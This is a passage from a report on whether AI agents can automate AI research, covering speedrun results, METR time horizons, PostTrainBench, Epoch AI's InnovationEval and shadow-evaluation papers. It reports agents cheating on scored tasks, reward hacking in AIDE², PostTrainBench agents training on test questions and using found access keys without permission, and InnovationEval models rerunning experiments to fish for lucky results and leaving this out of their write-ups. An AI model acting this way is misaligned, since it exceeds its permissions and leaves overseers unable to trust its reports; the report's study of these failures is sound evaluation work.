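Some evidence suggests that speedrun improvements carry over to larger models. According to METR, developers have since used Muon to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Jordan also tested a whole recipe by scaling the speedrun code of 18 October 2024 up to 1.5 billion parameters, about 12 times the original size. The resulting model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. The run cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's code.

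Nanochat, Karpathy's project for training small chat models, provides similar evidence. Its *Leaderboard* ranks entries by "time to GPT-2", the time needed on eight H100 chips to beat the largest GPT-2's average score on 22 tests. OpenAI spent 168 hours and about $43,000 training that model in 2019. By January 2026, Karpathy could beat its score in 3.04 hours for about $73. In a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, he credited the speedrun with many of the latest improvements. Nanochat measures performance on a range of tests instead of validation loss, so the gains did not come only from fitting that one measure.

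These examples are only the successes, though, and 1.5 billion parameters is still tiny for a modern model. METR cites research that found the largest efficiency gains come from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. Such an innovation may not help a model with 124 million parameters, in which case a speedrunner would discard it. Other methods work only on small models. Jordan himself agreed that some speedrun methods are unlikely to scale.

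Even on small models, the best method depends on the available computing power. Q Labs runs a related contest, the NanoGPT Slowrun, in which entrants try to reach the lowest loss within a time limit. Approaches vary considerably between tracks with different limits.

The agents' gains seem less likely than the human ones to transfer to other models. The speedrun's maintainer considered the agents' adjustments less useful for other models than the changes to design or software that people often submit. Prime Intellect isn't strongly convinced that the methods from its own experiment would work at larger scale, and OpenAI says its test doesn't demonstrate the ability to design and run training at the frontier.

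Even when a method carries over to the larger model, researchers still have to test it there, without the quick feedback that made it easy to find. METR notes that the effect of some changes to a frontier model's pretraining may not be clear until the developer has spent millions of dollars on computing. Pretraining Olmo 3 took about 47 days, so the 3% gain of June 2026, applied in full, would have saved the team less than a day and a half, before counting the time needed to test the change at larger sizes.

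## Research-engineering tests with a time limit

The speedrun doesn't limit how long people or agents can work. Other tests limit the time or money each side can use and compare how far each gets, so an agent's result can be expressed as an amount of human work.

### RE-Bench

Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR published RE-Bench in 2024. Its seven research-engineering tasks include making a fine-tuning script run faster, repairing a damaged language model and building a scaffold that helps a model solve programming problems. The human results come from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts.

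The tasks produce scores in different units, so METR put them on a common scale. The solution everyone starts from gets 0, and a strong reference solution, prepared in advance, gets 1. If the starting solution has a raw score of 20 and the reference 60, a raw score of 50 becomes (50 − 20)/(60 − 20), or 0.75. Someone who beats the reference scores above 1. About a quarter of the expert attempts matched or beat the reference, and 82% made at least some progress.

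With two hours for each task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high. Either side could divide its hours among separate attempts and keep the best, so a 32-hour human score could be the best of four eight-hour attempts. The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as people, which gave them the lead at two hours, but they gained much less than people did from extra time.

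Those agents ran on 2024 models. In July 2026, METR still described agents as better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, but newer models continue to make progress for longer. In METR's speedrun experiment, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 kept finding small gains after spending thousands of dollars.

The experts have probably lost their narrow lead at eight hours. METR now counts an RE-Bench attempt as a success if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. The longest 50% time horizons exceed 12 hours, so a leading model should pass an eight-hour task more often than not. This inference relies on time horizons measured across all of METR's tasks, though, and RE-Bench may be harder than the rest.

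### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model. The new model has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks, and its score is the old running time divided by the new one. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3x. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 52x. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

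Speedups multiply, so 52x does not mean that Mythos Preview does 13 times as much work as the researcher. It is slightly less than three successive fourfold speedups (4^2.85 ≈ 52). If each took as long as the first, a person would need 11 to 23 hours to reach 52x. Later gains are usually harder to find, so the real time could be much longer, but Anthropic doesn't report how long a person would take.

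The score also depends on how slow the starting code was. If a program wastes 98% of its running time, removing the waste makes it 50 times as fast. For this reason, Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speedup and considers the comparisons between models and with a person more informative. On the speedrun, where people had already removed most of the waste, Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%.

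Even a 52-fold speedup of a developer's real training code would shorten the development cycle by much less. The team in the first section's example spends 18 days on labour and 42 waiting for experiments and training. If all of that waiting became 52 times shorter, it would take 0.8 days, and the team would finish in 18.8 days instead of 60, about 3.2 times as fast. The team would also still have to decide what to train, whereas Anthropic's task comes with a fixed goal and measure of success.

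### How METR fits a time horizon

A time horizon combines results from many tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170, including the seven from RE-Bench. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four files, take a person a few seconds. One task that takes about an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another. One eight-hour task is to rewrite parts of a program for a graphics chip so that it tests trading strategies 30 times as fast.

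METR first times skilled professionals on each task and averages the successful attempts. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. Agents then attempt each task several times, and METR marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, it fits a curve to each agent's results:

*p* = σ((log *h* − log *t*) · β)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*), which turns any number into a probability. The fit gives *h*, the 50% time horizon, and β, which measures how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal (*h*/*t*)^β.

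Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of its attempts at two-hour tasks, 50% at eight-hour tasks and 20% at 32-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4, 1 and 1/4. A curve with *h* = 8 hours and β = 1 matches all three, so the agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours and an 80% horizon of two hours. Real results are more scattered, so METR uses the curve that fits them best. If β were 0.6, the success rate would fall more gradually as tasks got longer, and the 80% horizon would be a tenth of the 50% horizon.

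A model with a 50% success rate usually does better on some tasks than on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Each doubling of the horizon also does not represent an equal gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Increasing a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

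### The latest values and their weaknesses

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) lists these values from METR's data file as it stood on 6 October 2026. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
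| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, so the better model for a long task depends on how often a team can tolerate failure. The intervals also overlap so much that the ranking of most of these models is uncertain.

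METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly resampling its tasks and the agents' attempts and refitting the curve. An unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon, so Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any single value. In their 2025 paper, they found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to Metavert, METR's later fit gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023.

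The upper limits are high because METR has few long tasks. Only 5 of the 228 in its suite take a person 16 hours or more, and METR can't locate an agent's horizon on the curve until the agent starts failing. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, including the 17.4 hours for Mythos Preview. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) adds that the figures for how long people take are more often guesses for long tasks than for short ones.

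Even measured human times can be too short, because METR averages only the successful attempts, and people who gave up on a task would probably have needed longer than those who finished. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47% but changes the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The analysis did not test for the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time too.

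Cheating has become at least as serious a problem. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find attempts that may have exploited the scoring. Several people then review them and correct the results. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon depended on how METR treated cheating. It was about 11.3 hours when METR counted attempts with cheating as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these estimates robust.

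An example shows how the gap can become so large. Suppose an agent attempts a 16-hour task ten times, with four honest successes, two honest failures and four cheats. Its success rate is 40% if cheats count as failures, 67% if they are left out and 80% if they count as successes. With β = 1, this task alone would imply a horizon of about 11, 32 or 64 hours, respectively. Counting cheats as failures may be too harsh, since the agent might have succeeded honestly, but leaving them out favours an agent that cheats whenever it gets stuck.

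In November 2026, METR responded to the shortage of long tasks with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse where success depended on judgement. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the results useful.

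### The expenditure horizon

A time horizon has two other weaknesses that longer tasks would not fix. It records only success or failure, so an agent that narrowly misses the target gets the same score as one that achieves nothing. It also doesn't fully specify how much an agent may spend. At $150 an hour, eight hours of human labour cost $1,200, but an agent could pass an eight-hour task after using $50,000 of computing.

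In July 2026, METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which addresses both. It is the budget at which an agent and a person would improve a result by the same amount. The agent would improve it more on a smaller budget, and the person would on a larger one. METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, where each improvement is measured as a percentage.

METR estimated the cost of the human labor behind a 1% speedup. Two contributors' estimates for six records came to about 14 hours of work per 1%. An AI model's estimates for all the recent records came to about 10 hours, or about 16 after a correction for its underestimates on those six. At $150 an hour, 16 hours cost $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. The cost per 1% stayed surprisingly steady as the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half.

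METR plotted the agents' speedup against the combined cost of running the model and its experiments. Agents made most of their progress early and then levelled off, while the human line kept rising by 1% for every $2,500. The expenditure horizon is where the two lines cross.

Opus 4.8's horizon was $3,300. At that cost, the agent and the person would each have made training about 1.3% faster (3,300/2,500), and the person would have worked for 22 hours. GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300, equivalent to about 15 hours. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizons were zero. METR estimates that people had put about 1,650 hours into the speedrun by April 2026, worth roughly $250,000.

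These figures depend heavily on the assumed human cost:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If people need only $1,000 for each 1%, both agents are nearly worthless as substitutes, and GPT-5.5 does slightly better. METR thinks it has probably underestimated human effort, since it couldn't fully count earlier research or casual discussion of ideas. If so, the true horizons are longer. The agents also ran their experiments wastefully, and experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost in most runs. A better setup would lower that cost, but METR doubts that it would change the horizons dramatically.

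METR suggests that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, while people can go on to find others. An agent that beats a person on a $1,000 budget would therefore probably find little more if it were run again for another $1,000. If agents' returns one day no longer fall faster than people's, the lines may never cross and the measure will no longer apply. METR says that if this happened throughout frontier AI research, it would amount to automated AI R&D by many definitions.

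The expenditure horizon covers agents working alone, so it could miss a large benefit from people and agents working together. It also doesn't measure calendar time. The horizon would be the same whether a team spent $3,300 in an afternoon on many machines or over a week on one.

### What passing a day-long task means

A "day-long" task is one that would take a person a day of work. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent four times as fast would finish an eight-hour task in two hours.

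The task times are also for a person who is new to the project. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some problems from METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than they fitted the maintainers' times. A task that takes a newcomer eight hours could therefore take someone who knows the code anywhere from about 27 minutes to an hour and a half.

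Passing a test is a lower standard than producing work that a team would use. METR's *Notes* summarizes a study of code changes that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. Inside OpenAI, where tasks are less tidy, agents working alone completed an estimated 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours in October 2026, according to the company's *Research acceleration*.

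Speeding up the trading program doesn't produce an AI system, but a good solution to RE-Bench's scaffolding task is a better AI system in the narrowest sense, and an agent may well finish that task within a day. Either task would be only a small part of the work needed to build a successor to a frontier model.

A developer that trained a successor in a day would need longer than that to measure the successor's time horizon. METR makes about 1,000 runs to measure one model. In theory the runs take about a day, but with setup, breakdowns and checks for cheating, the process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

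## AI agents asked to improve a model or produce new research

In 2026, several groups gave agents broader tasks than those in the timed tests: rewriting a scaffold, post-training a model, inventing a training method or answering an open research question. The agents did best when a program could score each attempt within hours, and worst when only an expert could tell whether the result was good.

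### A scaffold that rewrites a scaffold

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) reports an early success in improving a scaffold. The agent repeatedly took a set of tests and rewrote its own code, and its score on part of SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%. However, it started with only the minimum code it needed to edit itself, so it had plenty of easy improvements to find.

Weco, a company that makes AI research agents, built AIDE, an agent that writes candidate machine-learning programs, runs them and builds on the most promising ones. In AIDE², an outer loop rewrites AIDE itself, according to AI Engineer's profile of the company. The loop tests every new version on the same fixed budget and keeps only those that score better. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) reports that the loop ran for eight days and ended with a scaffold that beat one that experts had tuned by hand for two years.

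According to an overview by iCompaas, the loop made 100 rewrites and rejected about 90% of its proposals. The gain was 0.053 on MLE-Bench Lite, a selection of machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. The p-value was 0.0024, so chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in 400 trials.

These figures imply a rewrite about every two hours and an accepted one about every 19 hours (8 × 24 / 10). By its own measure, AIDE² typically built a better scaffold within a day, but a single day's improvement was probably too small to confirm. If the ten or so accepted rewrites contributed equally to the gain of 0.053, each added about 0.005. The p-value implies that the whole gain was about three times its standard error, so the standard error was about 0.017, more than three times the average gain per rewrite.

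The main weakness is reward hacking, also called specification gaming. Weco kept some test data private to limit it, and the rate fell from 63% to 34% over the run, compared with 42% for the hand-tuned scaffold. At 34%, somebody still has to check the agent's results. These figures come from Weco itself.

### Post-training a small model in ten hours

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could improve the model rather than the scaffold. Each agent received a base model (one that has only been pretrained), a test to improve it on, one H100 chip and ten hours. The benchmark has 28 combinations of model and test, from four base models of up to four billion parameters and seven tests.

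The agent starts with no training code or data, but it can search the web. It may not train on the test questions, change the scoring program or fine-tune a different model. Another language model looks for violations, and an agent that cheats gets the base model's score.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to make Google's Gemma-3-4B better at HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. It searched for coding examples, wrote a training program and filtered out anything that resembled the test questions. It then started training on 203,178 examples, which would have taken almost 15 hours. When that attempt timed out, fewer than four hours remained. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and raised the score from the base model's zero to 28.7%, then to 37.3% with 30,000 examples. The calls to Opus 4.5 cost $4.62.

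Some of the seven tests leave more room for improvement than others. Rank and colleagues therefore give each test a weight proportional to 1/(*s*ₒ − *s*ᵦ), where *s*ₒ is the score of the developer's own post-trained version and *s*ᵦ is the base model's score. With these weights, the share of the overall gap between the two models that an agent closes equals the average of the shares it closes on the seven tests.

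In March 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2% overall. The base models scored 7.5% and the developers' own versions 51.1%, so it closed (23.2 − 7.5)/(51.1 − 7.5), or 36%, of the gap. (*AI R&D Automation*, an online summary, gives a slightly higher 25–28% for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.)

About 60% of Opus 4.6's gain came from two tests. On function calling, in which a model has to write a correctly formatted request to another program, the score rose from 1.5% to 75.9%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score rose from 8.5% to 25.5%, while random guessing would get 25%. The base models scored below chance partly because they often failed to answer in the required format, so the agent may have taught them little beyond the format. With a few worked examples in the prompt and no training, the base models averaged 18.1% across the seven tests.

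*TrainExplorer* (November 2026) has newer results for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B. They are not directly comparable with the March averages, which cover all four.

| Agent | Overall score | Share of gap closed | Function calling | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 19.9% | 38% | 0% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.5% | 57% | 46.0% | 8.0% |
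| Kimi K3 | 30.3% | 64% | 0% | 28.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8% | 65% | 47.0% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5% | 79% | 93.5% | 13.6% |
| Developer's own version | 44.8% | 100% | 84.0% | 49.2% |

The agents are still erratic. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the developer at function calling but did poorly at creative writing, and two agents left function calling scores at zero. Scaffolds designed for this benchmark can raise scores further. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists AutoTrainess among them, which divides the work into explicit stages for planning, data, training and evaluation.

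By March, agents' models had already outscored developers' own versions on single tests. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Developers typically use thousands of GPU-hours for post-training, but they are trying to make a model good at many things. An agent can therefore build a better post-trained model within a day if "better" means a higher score on one test. PostTrainBench measures each model only on the test the agent was targeting, so nobody knows how much other ability these models lost.

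Some agents also broke the rules. They trained on test questions, submitted a version of the model that its developer had already post-trained, or found access keys to paid AI services and used them without permission to generate training data.

### Reinventing a published training method

An agent can do well on PostTrainBench with methods it finds on the web. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's first attempt to test whether agents can invent their own methods. The test, InnovationEval, compares an agent's method with one from a recent paper that the model has never seen. The first paper was on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a form of post-training in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

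Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, enough to run 125 GPUs for a day. The agents had to develop a new method that beat a strong existing one, without internet access. Epoch AI measured how much of SDPO's improvement they achieved.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar wall-clock times and counted only legitimate gains, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods the model already had access to. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

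Both models nevertheless reported success. They had repeated almost identical training runs so that a lucky one would make the method look better. Fable 5 described some reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). It mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its write-up. Both also overstated how original their methods were. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of an agent's research carefully, which makes the agent less useful.

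Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished its write-up, and they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. So besides being short of ideas, the agents had trouble getting a known idea to work.

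### Open research questions

Agents in InnovationEval still have a score to improve, but much research has no such score. Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences for blind peer review. One of three papers by the AI Scientist-v2 system scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop in 2025.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) consider a paper's acceptance weak evidence of an AI system's research ability. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results suggest that a second committee would reject about half the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. A system with a 10% chance of acceptance per paper has an 88% chance of getting at least one of 20 papers accepted.

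Kirgis and colleagues developed shadow evaluations, in which an agent receives the central question of a finished but unpublished paper and writes its own paper on it. The original authors then grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

The first two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, from researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other, from the University of Toronto, was how a model that makes predictions from tables could detect that new data differ from the data it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days in the OpenClaw scaffold, with $3,000 for calls to the model, additional computing credits, and web access.

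Both papers failed. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 (reject) and the data paper scored 1 (strong reject).

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They needed human help with only one technical fault, in OpenClaw. The engineering went better than most of the team had expected, as 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

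The agents then dropped those ideas too quickly. On the persona question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five. On the data question, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It spent the remaining days arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

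Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and found many of the faults that the original authors later criticized. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without redesigning the experiments or starting again. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer.

The agents managed their resources just as badly. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that they spent $1,130 and $1,235 on the model. One agent stopped seven hours before its deadline, shortly after another negative review. Both papers also exceeded the NeurIPS page limit, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them without review.

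To check whether the model or the scaffold had caused the problems, Kirgis and colleagues gave the data question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. This agent had the opposite budget problem, spending its $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It improved on the earlier attempt by finding and using real-world data, but it still contributed nothing new.

None of the agents inflated their results the way the models in Epoch AI's test had. They usually started with an attractive claim and dropped it when the evidence went against it.

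### Alignment research with a clear score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from Anthropic's Fellows Program, reports much greater success. The agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in a model, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). They proposed training methods and data, post-trained the model, and tried to improve its scores on several safety benchmarks at once without greatly reducing its general ability.

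The human baseline came from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat this baseline. These methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for, in longer conversations designed to reveal bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

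The comparison probably favours the agents. The researchers' methods were "one-shot", which suggests that they could not revise a method after seeing its score, and these methods were compared with the best of the agents' methods. Still, the gains on larger models and the unseen benchmark indicate that the agents did more than exploit one set of questions. Kirgis and colleagues list an earlier experiment with a similar outcome, in which agents did better than people with limited time at developing ways for a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one.

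### Why cheap checks help agents

| Experiment | How agents could judge an attempt | Human work they had to match | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE² | Benchmark score, about every two hours | Two years of hand-tuning | Ahead, by Weco's figures |
| PostTrainBench | Benchmark score after each training run | Developers' post-training, typically thousands of GPU-hours | Behind overall, ahead on some single tests |
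| Anthropic's alignment experiment | Several safety benchmarks | Up to eight hours per researcher | Ahead |
| InnovationEval | Benchmark score that varies between identical runs | A published method | 15% of the human gain |
| Shadow evaluations | AI reviews of uncertain accuracy | Months of research | Both papers rejected |

When ideas can be tested quickly, an agent can make up for poor judgement by trying more of them. Suppose one in ten of an agent's ideas works and one in three of a good researcher's does. On average, the agent needs ten attempts to find a good idea and the researcher needs three. If each attempt takes two hours, the agent finishes in 20 hours, and it can work through the night. If each attempt takes three days, the agent needs a month and the researcher needs nine days.

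The check also has to be reliable. Suppose 10 of 100 attempts by the same agent are good ideas, and the check passes all of them but also one in ten of the bad ones. Then 10 good ideas and 9 bad ones will pass, so nearly half the accepted changes will be worthless. An agent that repeats a run until it gets a lucky score makes this worse.

Kirgis and colleagues asked Fable 5 to improve their own scaffold after some trial runs. This was the same kind of work as AIDE²'s, but Fable 5 had no score to guide it, only the records of the trial runs. It made broad changes based on a single example and did not fix the main problems.

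Checks that are easy to run are also useful for training agents, because developers can turn the scores into rewards. RSI-Dojo, for example, generates large numbers of post-training tasks for agents to practise on. A program that could reliably grade research papers might bring similar progress in open-ended research. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations rejected both papers. Neither paper was good, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewers recognize good work or reject everything.

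Without such a program, people have to check the work. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team behind the shadow evaluations spent more than a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that where research is hard to supervise, people and agents may miss the same systematic errors and wrongly conclude that the work succeeded. If so, apparent success at open-ended research would be weaker evidence than success on a benchmark.

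The difficulty of checking results doesn't fully explain how well agents do. The agents in Epoch AI's test had a score to work with and still failed. They had to compete with a published method, while the alignment agents had to beat at most eight hours of one person's work. On RE-Bench, too, agents did well against people with little time and worse against people with more. AIDE² is the exception to this pattern, if Weco's figures are correct.

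### How much the failures prove

The negative results come from very few cases. The twelve collaborators in the shadow evaluations had given the agents a median 30% chance of writing an acceptable paper. If that was right for each paper, both would fail 49% of the time (0.7²), so the two rejections alone are weak evidence that the estimate was too high. The low grades and repeated mistakes are stronger evidence. Epoch AI's test covers a single innovation, which may have been unusually hard to rediscover.

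The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They released the reviews, along with the logs for the paper that is now public, so others can judge the work.

The models are also improving quickly. On PostTrainBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, less than half of Opus 4.6's score the following March. In the speedrun experiment described earlier, Fable 5 closed about twice as much of the gap to the human record as Opus 4.8, according to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. The shadow evaluations mainly used Opus 4.8, so a stronger model might well do better on them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to try Fable 5, but Anthropic has deliberately limited that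 model's abilities in frontier AI R&D. If the same limits applied in Epoch AI's test, Fable 5's failure there may understate what the unrestricted model can do.

But these gains were on tasks that are easy to score, and they may not carry over to open-ended work. When Kirgis and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 a lot of extended reasoning instead of none, its literature reviews and writing improved, but its errors of judgement remained. GPT-5.6 Sol made most of the same errors.

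The tests are difficult to repeat on newer models. Astra's high score on InnovationEval probably came from remembering the paper, so Epoch AI needs a more recent innovation for each new generation of models. One of the two papers from the shadow evaluations is already public, so it will soon be useless for testing new models.

It is also unclear how much of AI development requires open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues note that they don't know how far frontier developers depend on it and how far they advance by improving well-specified scores. The more they rely on scores, the less the two rejected papers matter for the speed of AI progress. ("How short the time between AI generations can become" considers research taste as a limit on the whole cycle.)

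## Studies of how much faster engineers work with AI

The one-day test allows people and AI to work together, so it also matters how much faster engineers work with AI. The strongest studies cover ordinary software and early AI tools. Later studies find much larger gains, partly because the tools improved and partly because their designs are weaker.

### A trial in which AI slowed people down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so other differences between the groups tend to even out. The participants were 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. On average, they had worked on their project for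 five years, and the project had 1.1 million lines of code.

The programmers listed bugs and features they wanted to work on and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They worked on 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, most used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own working time, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for. Because the programmers defined each task before it was assigned, AI could not improve the result simply by producing longer code or more pieces of work.

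Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and after the study they still believed it had saved 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. The programmers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, but not at judging the effect of AI. Their error is a reason to be careful with surveys in which engineers estimate their own speedup, such as the one in "AI companies' figures on automating their own research".

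Screen recordings showed that programmers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, and several programmers said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project.

Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing from this setting and say their results are compatible with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code. Two earlier trials with set exercises, one of which was to write a basic web server, found speedups of 21% and 56%. The models in METR's trial are also several generations old, so the 19% slowdown does not show how current tools affect speed.

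### Why the second trial gave no clear answer

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 programmers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, so they worked about 1.2 times as fast (1/0.82). The 95% confidence interval ran from 38% less time to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

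METR believes these figures probably understate the benefit, because the people who gain most from AI were the least willing to take part. More programmers than before refused to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

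Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI cuts three of them to half an hour and makes no difference to the other seven. All ten take 15.5 hours instead of 20, a saving of 22.5%. If the programmer withholds from a study two of the three tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining eight take 14.5 hours instead of 16, and the measured saving is only about 9%.

Measuring time per task also stops working when one person runs several agents at once. Suppose a programmer supervises three agents for two hours, and each completes a task that would take two hours by hand. Each task takes two hours from start to finish, so AI seems to have saved no time, although the programmer has done six hours of work in two. Counting only the time the programmer spent on each task, 40 minutes, would give the correct threefold speedup. But participants who switched between tasks while waiting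 for an agent found it hard to report how long they had spent on each.

Some participants also said the quality of their finished work depended on whether they had used AI. For example, they might write more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other. In that case, the study is comparing the time needed to produce different work.

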